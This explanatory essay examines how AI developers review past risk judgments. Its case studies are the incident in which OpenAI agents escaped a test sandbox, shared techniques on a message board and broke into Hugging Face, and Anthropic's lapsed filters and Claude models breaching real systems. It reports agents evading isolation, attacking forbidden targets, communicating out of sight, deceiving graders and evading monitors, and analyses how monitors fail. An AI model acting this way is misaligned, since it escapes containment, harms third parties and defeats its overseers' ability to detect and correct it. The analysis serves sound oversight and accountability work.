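# How AI developers should review their own past risk judgments after surprises

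## What is a review of past risk judgments, and what counts as a surprise?

A risk judgment is a recorded conclusion about how likely or how severe some harm is, or about whether an AI model has reached a dangerous ability. Examples are "the risk of sabotage is very low" and "this model cannot yet help an amateur build a weapon". The companies that build the most capable models publish many such judgments, and later events show that some were wrong. A retrospective review examines whether a past risk judgment was accurate and whether it was reasonable at the time. A judgment can be one without the other, and much of the difficulty of an honest review is in assessing the two separately.

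### How developers judge risk

The work starts with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, in some dangerous field. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published such policies by the end of 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The most common dangers in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

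*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place during development too. A group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the policy was on the way. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which it identifies risks, analyses capabilities and then explicitly decides whether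 the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report, which sets out its argument about the level of catastrophic risk its models pose. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a new report every three to six months. Staff specialists draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated safety official then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. The board normally hears of the decision afterwards. It has to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already impose.

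The first of these reports, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated sabotage by AI models and known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel types of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In the same month, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was getting harder to confidently rule out one of its research thresholds, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". These ratings are particular people's opinions, based on limited evidence, so a reviewer has more to examine than test scores.

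### Accuracy and reasonableness

After something goes wrong, people tend to ask three questions together, though each needs different evidence: what happened, whether the earlier judgment was accurate, and whether it was reasonable at the time.

Reviewers establish what happened from logs, witnesses and dates, then compare the risk judgment with those facts to assess its accuracy. If the judgment was "this model cannot do X", one clear demonstration of X refutes it. If it was a probability, a single event proves very little, because a harm with a 2% chance still occurs one time in fifty. Reviewers can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur, but that takes many judgments. A phrase like "very low" is even harder to score unless someone has said what range of probabilities it stands for.

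Whether a judgment was accurate also depends on the threshold's wording, which can change. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, but since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says that its models may give such actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). There may be good reasons for the change. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify a threshold, or find another way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A reviewer therefore has to check an old judgment against the wording that applied when it was made. Otherwise, a mistaken judgment that a model had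 not crossed the threshold could later be counted as correct, and no one would learn from the mistake.

Whether a risk judgment was reasonable depends on what evidence the people making it had or could have obtained with reasonable effort, whether their conclusion followed from that evidence, and whether they answered the objections raised. Reviewers can assess all of this without waiting for an outcome. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR was assessing the reasoning, so the risk may still have been very low.

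Developers' own rules can blur the distinction between whether a decision was correct and whether it was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's policy requires the company, when reviewing past reports and decisions, to discuss certain decisions to deploy models internally and whether they appear "reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". New information bears on whether a decision was correct, but not on whether it was reasonable at the time, unless the company should already have had that information. The review also covers missed safety goals and departures from the safeguards that the previous report described. The policy's section on this review does not expressly require the company to assess whether its earlier risk ratings were right.

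Reasoning can be sound or unsound, and the outcome can be good or bad, so there are four combinations. In each of the invented examples below, a developer judges the chance that someone will use a new model for a serious crime within six months of release.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Staff test the model for four weeks, consult two outside specialists, answer their objections and estimate 2%. No crime occurs. | Staff do exactly the same work and estimate 2%. In the fourth month a crime occurs. |
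| Unsound reasoning | Staff copy the previous model's 2% without testing the new one. No crime occurs. | Staff copy the previous model's 2% and ignore a tester's written warning. A crime occurs by the route the tester described. |

The staff in the top row did the same work and deserve the same marks, however different the two cases feel. Marking down the team whose model someone misused would be outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the information behind it was the same. The bottom left cell is probably the more dangerous one for a company, because nothing prompts anyone to review it, and the staff who copied the number have a clean record and will very likely copy it again.

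### Other inquiries that look similar

An incident investigation establishes what physically or technically happened, and why. It may also examine earlier risk judgments, but even an excellent investigation need not. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That scope excluded any judgments OpenAI's staff had made before July 7 about how likely such a break-in was.

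An audit compares conduct with a written rule. Anthropic's policy commits it to commissioning one from a third party roughly every year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In an earlier self-check, in October 2024, Anthropic looked back on the first year of its policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The weak evaluations also matter to a retrospective review, since they can make a model look safer than it is. The delay hardly matters to such a review, because following every procedure on time is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging the danger well.

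A fresh risk assessment is about the risks ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing their likelihood and consequences, evaluating whether they are acceptable, and mitigating them. Someone doing this today should use everything known today, but a reviewer asking whether last year's judgment was reasonable must not use what was learned after it was made. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced outside assessments of its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. A poor result would be a reason to change these, but would not by itself show that an earlier rating was careless. Models, safeguards and knowledge change between assessments, so a new rating can differ from the old one even when both were right.

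### Five kinds of surprise

A surprise is an event or discovery that the developer had judged unlikely or had not considered, whether or not it caused harm. Surprises usually prompt these reviews, and the kind of surprise affects which judgments people think to examine.

Harmful events get the most attention. The Hugging Face intrusion is an example, since the models obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). There is seldom any doubt that a harmful event calls for a review, but knowing about the harm affects how the reviewer interprets everything they read afterwards.

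A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had been using its models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of its most capable models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took the model itself or reached customer data, The Next Web reported. A case like this shows that the defences held if a second safeguard prevented the harm, but not if nobody happened to try to cause any.

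A capability that arrives early can be a surprise even if it causes no incident, as when a developer expects a model to reach some ability in two years and it does so in six months. Astra reaching the Critical threshold was a large event, but OpenAI had warned of the possibility before it announced the result. Whether it was a surprise, and to whom, depends on what forecasts people had written down before the tests. Without such a forecast, almost any advance can seem expected in hindsight.

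A developer may also find that a safeguard has not been working. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its biological-weapons filters had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, and it corrected one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". It found no clearly concerning misuse in that traffic, but the rating was still inaccurate because the risk had been higher than Anthropic had believed. This case shows why a review should assess the accuracy of a judgment separately from the outcome.

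The remaining kind of surprise is a danger that was judged likely but did not occur. Suppose a developer puts the chance of large-scale fraud with a new model at 90%, restricts access, and sees no fraud for a year. The estimate may have been far too high, or it may have been right and the 10% outcome occurred. Or the restrictions may have worked, in which case lifting them because "nothing happened" would be a serious mistake. Only a review of the reasoning and the safeguards can begin to tell these three explanations apart.

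There is also a statistical reason to look at these cases. Suppose a developer's staff rated each of ten dangers 90% likely, no safeguard could have prevented any of them, and three occurred. A company that reviews only harmful events will find three correct warnings and conclude that its staff forecast well. It will miss the seven false alarms, which show that the forecasters were badly overconfident. Over the years, such a company can discover risks it underestimated but won't learn that it overestimated others, and it may go on paying for precautions against the wrong things.

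A careless review of false alarms would teach people to keep quiet. But a well-founded warning about something that never happened belongs in the top row of the table, with the sound reasoning, and a reviewer who judges accuracy and reasonableness separately can record that. A missed catastrophe does far more harm than an unnecessary precaution, so a sensible developer will guard against dangers it considers unlikely, and most of those precautions will look unnecessary afterwards.

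### Three tests of a review

The first question about a review is whether the reviewers are independent. The people who made a judgment usually know the most about it, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its current risk reports may not hold a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on it for repeat business. Conflicts of interest are at least as serious a concern when the review covers a past mistake.

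A review should also assess a risk judgment by the information available when it was made. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it happened, affects honest reviewers as well as hostile ones. The main protection is a record of documents, messages, estimates and data from before anyone knew the outcome. Where that record is thin, reviewers have to rely on what people remember believing after they have learned the outcome.

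Finally, a review should be able to detect groupthink, which is premature agreement in a cohesive group whose members suppress or discount doubts. A published risk report is a poor place to look for it, because the signatures are the same whether everyone was convinced or some members had stopped arguing. The reviewer therefore needs to read the drafts and internal messages and talk to the people who took part in the discussions.

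## What did OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face intrusion examine?

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before. Most of it is an incident investigation, in which OpenAI's staff reconstructed what the AI agents did, often to the minute, and explained which defences failed. They wrote far less about what people at the company had known and decided beforehand, which a retrospective review needs to cover.

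The intrusion grew out of a test OpenAI was running with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped their closed test environment through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then combined exposed login details with further flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's servers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

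### The warnings in May and June

Agents had been leaving files in the package service since at least April 20. On May 12 one of them left a note asking others for a file it needed, and such notes soon became a makeshift message board. By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.

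OpenAI's account of this first sighting does not identify the team, mention any decision, or say whether anyone wrote the observation down. The research model that later drove the intrusion trained during the weeks when the board existed.

On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

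Two weeks before the intrusion, responders had a largely correct but incomplete picture of what the agents were doing. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and OpenAI describes finding evidence of that only on July 5. Still, the responders knew enough to see that the isolation was failing. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. Perhaps they thought hostile-looking traffic was normal in a test that asks models to attack software. That would have been a risk judgment, and a reviewer would want to know whether they had heard about the internet access in May.

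### The decision to resume in July

Late on July 4 the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's developer, and on July 7 the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

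According to OpenAI, neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI does not say whether anyone told those leaders. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps a leader read a message about the board and thought it unimportant. OpenAI's wording is compatible with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

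The missing knowledge probably mattered a great deal. Closing the hole in one piece of software was sensible for someone who knew only about the compromised service, but anyone who also knew that agents had been trading techniques for weeks would have had to ask whether they would simply find another. By July 8 the agents had found one and were back on the internet, with a new message board to replace the one the repair had incidentally wiped. A fully informed leader might still have restarted the tests, perhaps with closer monitoring. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, or how likely that person thought a repeat was.

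The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs less than six hours later. They found the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

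### Did the controls reflect what OpenAI understood "at the time"?

OpenAI writes that the restrictions on its test environment were a balance between security and usefulness, "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". That understanding is the right standard for judging the restrictions, but OpenAI cites no document from the period to show what people understood.

Existing documents, however, show that the general danger was already familiar to OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy then in force, discussed models that could bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services". It warned that such models, if they could also work for long periods without direction, could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on loss of control and on detecting and triaging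 critical safety incidents. Still, nobody could have listed the particular flaws the agents would find, some of which were unknown even to the service's developer.

In February, OpenAI had also judged whether its policy required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Outside critics argued that it did. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*. By July, OpenAI's agents were working unsupervised for days, but they ran on different models, so the February answer may have been correct when OpenAI gave it. A retrospective review should find out whether anyone reconsidered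 that answer as newer models arrived, but the August report does not address this.

Not everyone at OpenAI had the same understanding. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation published on September 29. It reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on schedule. The passage summarises the emails without quoting them, so it is hard to tell how specific the warning was. It could have been a general plea for more monitoring, which executives at such a company must hear often. Still, if the account is right, "OpenAI's understanding" was the view that prevailed after senior people had heard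 and rejected another one.

A claim that a risk was reasonable "at the time" also needs a specific date. Giving test agents a package service that could reach the internet may have been a reasonable risk in April, but it was much harder to defend on July 7, after agents had used it to reach the internet in May and taken control of the service in June.

### "Could" and "should"

In the technical report, OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI uses the same sentence with "should" in place of "could". Only "should" means that somebody fell short of a standard. OpenAI does not explain which it meant, or specify in either place which signals it was referring to or who ought to have responded.

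The words about hindsight also don't suit the June decision, because the responders recognised the message board at the time, on June 27. They didn't know it would lead to an attack on Hugging Face, but they didn't need to know that to ask whether a test should continue once its subjects had got around their isolation. A reviewer could answer that question, which is about OpenAI's standards for stopping a test, using only what was known that day.

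OpenAI has since changed those standards. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required a pause if someone had put it in that category. That decision would have depended on the same judgment that went wrong in June.

### Would the safeguards on OpenAI's products have caught it?

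OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the evidence for this is uneven.

Those products have filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, but OpenAI had switched them off for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI reports that the filters would have flagged the agents' output, though ExploitGym's tasks require working attacks, so the filters would presumably flag a legitimate attempt at a task as well as a breakout.

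OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which another model checks actions that need special permission before they go ahead. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, though OpenAI does not say how many runs there were. This test is more informative than one that considers only the subject the agents were working on, because it examines what they did.

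OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding a model in its products can cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but the intrusion involved a great many agents. In a later OpenAI test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time. If the product instructions and software reduced this to 0.56%, the chance that at least one agent would try in a thousand independent runs would still be above 99%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different tests and an attempt is not a success. But in July the message board quickly made one agent's discovery available to the rest, which makes a low rate per agent less reassuring.

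OpenAI made a stronger claim on September 1, when it wrote in its announcement about Astra that its production safeguards at the time of the intrusion "would have prevented" it. It cited retrospective testing but gave no details. Detecting an intrusion doesn't prevent it unless a person or system acts on the alert. On June 27, a tool detected suspicious activity and people investigated it competently, but the run continued.

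The stronger claim is almost certainly true in one sense. The production filters are meant to stop dangerous cybersecurity tasks from reaching the model, so many of the tests could hardly have begun with the filters on. But this tells us little about whether OpenAI had judged the risk well. It is more useful to ask why the company tested its most capable models with fewer protections than it gave its customers, and relied so heavily on the test environment's containment to make up the difference. ExploitGym was meant to measure how well the models could break into systems, so running it safely required an environment that would hold even if they were better at this than OpenAI expected.

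### A monitor that has already seen the answers

During the July evaluations, no monitor read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI also says that the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That may well be true of the August monitor. But OpenAI writes that, while reviewing past training runs, it improved its monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI does not say whether the monitor it tested for the paging claim included those improvements. If it did, the result is very weak evidence of what an earlier monitor would have caught.

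As a hypothetical example, suppose the incident left 100 transcripts of dangerous behaviour, and the monitor as it stood in early July would have flagged 30 of them. Engineers study the 70 it missed, rewrite its instructions to cover them, and run it again on the same 100. Now it flags 95. The July version would have missed most of the dangerous behaviour, but someone who hears only the second figure will conclude that OpenAI had an excellent tool in July and merely failed to switch it on. The second figure is also a poor guide to how the monitor will perform in the next incident, because the engineers fitted it to this one.

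The August report does not include a test of what the earlier monitor would have done. OpenAI could run one fairly easily by giving the July 7 version, with its instructions and alert level unchanged, the saved transcripts mixed with a large number of ordinary ones. The ordinary transcripts would show how often the monitor raises false alarms, which matters because staff soon stop paying attention to a monitor that pages them too often. If the old version catches the intrusion without too many false alarms, the failure lay in OpenAI's choice of where to run it, which is a risk judgment worth reviewing. If it doesn't, the company had also overestimated its monitoring.

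Even a fair result from July might not hold for later models. The July agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, which made them easy to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra can also sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers ask it to.

### What OpenAI left for later

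OpenAI writes that the August report focuses on technical lessons, and that a separate review of how the company responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation was still under way. That review would cover most of the unanswered questions about May, June and early July.

Even so, the report already includes remedies for how staff responded: triggers for escalating concerns, a list of teams that must take part, and clearer rules on who may stop a run. These are sensible, and waiting for a finished review before adopting any would have been reckless. But OpenAI chose them before publishing an explanation of why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Clearer rules should help if the staff lacked the authority to stop it, but much less if they thought the behaviour was normal or felt the pressure to keep testing that the two employees reportedly met when they complained.

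The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not fill this gap, because their remit began on July 7, the day the evaluations resumed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes other omissions from OpenAI's report, including the prompt that the researchers gave the agents. The lack of the staff's own words is a more serious omission for judging past decisions. OpenAI quotes its agents' reasoning in the blog post, but neither document quotes any message, ticket or note that an employee wrote in May, June or July.

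Those records may still come out through legal demands from state attorneys general. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. But employees who expect prosecutors to question them may be less willing to explain what they were thinking at the time.

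OpenAI has since written, on a running page of updates titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue" and later came to see that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This statement is about the intrusion itself, but seeing the problem as a security issue would also explain why staff repaired a security flaw and sent the same agents back to work between July 5 and 7. That explanation is only a guess until OpenAI publishes what the people involved wrote at the time. The September 1 post on Astra does not report any results from the process review.

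### Had the models reached the Critical threshold?

On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement on the intrusion, promising to take its completed review to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. That would have been a natural occasion to settle whether the models involved had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which outsiders were already asking.

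Under the 2025 policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In either case, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

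Several critics thought the internal model fairly clearly met OpenAI's threshold for Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said a plain reading of the policy supported the same conclusion, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

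Johnson also gave the best opposing argument. "All severity levels" might require the most serious kinds of flaw, such as ones that give control over the core of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. Agents did gain that sort of control over a machine in OpenAI's own network on July 19, but by adapting a flaw that was already public. One could add that the threshold describes what a model can do, and that an agent working alone might not have got nearly as far as the hundreds that pooled their discoveries in July.

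These doubts are weaker against the wording about novel attacks, which does not mention severity levels. OpenAI wrote in August that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face. To deny that the models met this part of the definition, OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy was not novel, or that the attack should be attributed to the group of agents rather than the model. Both arguments are possible, but the critics' reading seems more natural.

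OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, stated that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not mention the internal research model by name, and the August 26 report contains no rating for that model either. On September 1 OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that the research model never received the designation. OpenAI has not published any reasoning for this that others could check.

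By then the answer made little difference to the research model, since OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it on July 25, but it still matters for judging OpenAI's earlier conduct. If the model was already Critical in June, the company was unknowingly breaching its own policy by running it, and its method of rating models had failed when it was most needed. Anyone who takes up the question now will have to apply the policy's 2025 wording, because OpenAI was already rewriting the policy by August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

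## What happened when Anthropic reopened its own risk ratings?

In February 2026, Anthropic published four risk ratings that were definite enough for later reviewers to check. By September, it had corrected one of them, raised another for its newer models, and withdrawn its first explanation of several break-ins by those models.

### The weapons rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It based this rating partly on filters that check requests to its models in real time, and on manually vetting any user it exempted from those filters.

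In practice, about 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted had been exempt from the filters. They were contractors who help train the models by talking with them or rating their answers. The filters did not run on this traffic, about 133 million exchanges, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Outside vendors screened the contractors, The Next Web reports, and many vendors could not have stopped even a lone attacker with few resources. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of suspicious traffic, so there were no alerts to review.

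Anthropic wrote in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning the systems these contractors used. This admission is more useful than the new rating because it shows where the mistake was. Anthropic had left the contractors off its list of places to look, rather than weighing the danger from them and judging it small, so more careful reasoning about the items on the list would not have helped. A reviewer would still want to know whether anyone outside the group that wrote the report knew about the setting.

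To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent through these systems in the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

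The search's strength is that it covered every message rather than a sample, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions would have looked like part of the job. Suppose the 30 transcripts staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, and 20 of the 378 were genuine attempts to get help with a weapon. A random 30 would miss all 20 nearly one time in five. Staff could have read the other 348 as well.

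It also matters how often Sonnet 5 overlooks harmful content, but The Next Web gives no figure. Anthropic presumably knows which red-teaming exercises were meant to obtain dangerous biological information, so it could estimate this by checking what share of those transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also changed its rating of February's risk to "low". These conclusions are compatible because the search covered what contractors had done, while the rating covered what might have happened under the safeguards Anthropic actually had.

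Finding this gap also led Anthropic to think it more likely that there were similar ones it did not know about. This reasoning is sound, because a safeguard that fails unnoticed for eleven months is evidence that safeguards fail more often than Anthropic had assumed, and that it is slower to notice. The evidence applies beyond biological weapons, since Anthropic's case on sabotage also depends on monitoring that somebody has to switch on and keep running.

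### A higher rating from the same argument

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, a category similar to the sabotage category it used in February, as "low" instead of "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

The August rating was a new assessment rather than a correction of the February one. February's focused on Claude Opus 4.6, while August's focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased, somewhat more capable model called Model 2. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating because the incidents left it less certain. Stronger models could also have justified a higher rating, even if February's was right, but Anthropic did not give that as its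 reason.

Anthropic's August report divides misalignment into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The risk from each depends on how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up in testing, and that monitoring would probably catch most of the rest. Much of this argument depends on the claim that the models are poor at acting covertly. Anthropic concedes that if that claim is false, several of the others fail too.

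Someone can accept every step of such an argument and still reasonably raise the rating. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it contains a hidden mistake. A person who is 98% sure the argument is sound should put the overall risk at about 0.2%. Then models break into real companies' systems and nobody notices for months. The person can't find a faulty step, but is now only 90% sure there isn't one. The overall risk triples to about 0.6%, although the argument hasn't changed. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can honestly say both "our arguments still support very low" and "we rate the risk low".

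Anthropic did not give enough detail for anyone to check this reasoning. The incidents might have weakened its confidence in the claim about known misalignment, in the claim about monitoring, or in the list of dangers it had considered. Each possibility would call for different work, and for different evidence to justify lowering the rating again. According to a Claude model that reviewed the draft, senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides of the decision. A page setting out their reasons would have explained the rating much better than a general appeal to uncertainty.

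The blogger thezvi thinks "very low" was never a plausible overall rating, because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that its overall rating covers only misalignment that emerges by accident. But thezvi also points out that the report doesn't strictly define "very low", "low" and "medium", which makes the matter hard to settle. thezvi leans towards "medium".

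METR also found the argument weak but came closer to Anthropic's conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

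Their review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, the review suggests that the August rating was roughly right for reasons that will not last. An argument from limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model, and Anthropic already had one in Model 2.

Raising the rating was sensible, and probably more honest than leaving it unchanged. But Anthropic published the new rating with almost no explanation. If it moves the rating back to "very low" next year, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it has solved the problem or just become less concerned about it.

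### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic discovered the incidents behind the higher rating because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on July 23 and stopped all of them the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed.

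In each case the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. The case Anthropic judged the worst of the three exposed several hundred rows of one organisation's live data.

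Anthropic had no recorded rating for this danger, but it had been treating a test range of fictional targets as low-risk. In July it wrote that it needed to change how it thinks about such threats. The evidence took about a day to find once somebody looked, and some of it had been in the company's files since April, so it is hard to argue that nobody could reasonably have known. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic conceded that its security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact.

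The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter put the delay at roughly three months, but it was longer because the July search had missed an incident from January.

Anthropic explained the miss in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026. The July search covered runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it used AI agents to search a large volume of transcripts quickly. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside review, and found the fourth incident among them.

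The first search had a design flaw. Anthropic chose which tests to search based on its beliefs about which ones could reach the internet, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about exactly that. The second search avoided this problem by looking for traces of internet access in the transcripts themselves. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training runs unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, and no others as severe.

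Finding the four known incidents again is a useful minimum test, but not a strong one, because the people who designed the search already knew about them. Using Claude as the reader also raises some concern. In separate tests, Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's own reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The large search did find that incident, but it might have missed a less conspicuous one.

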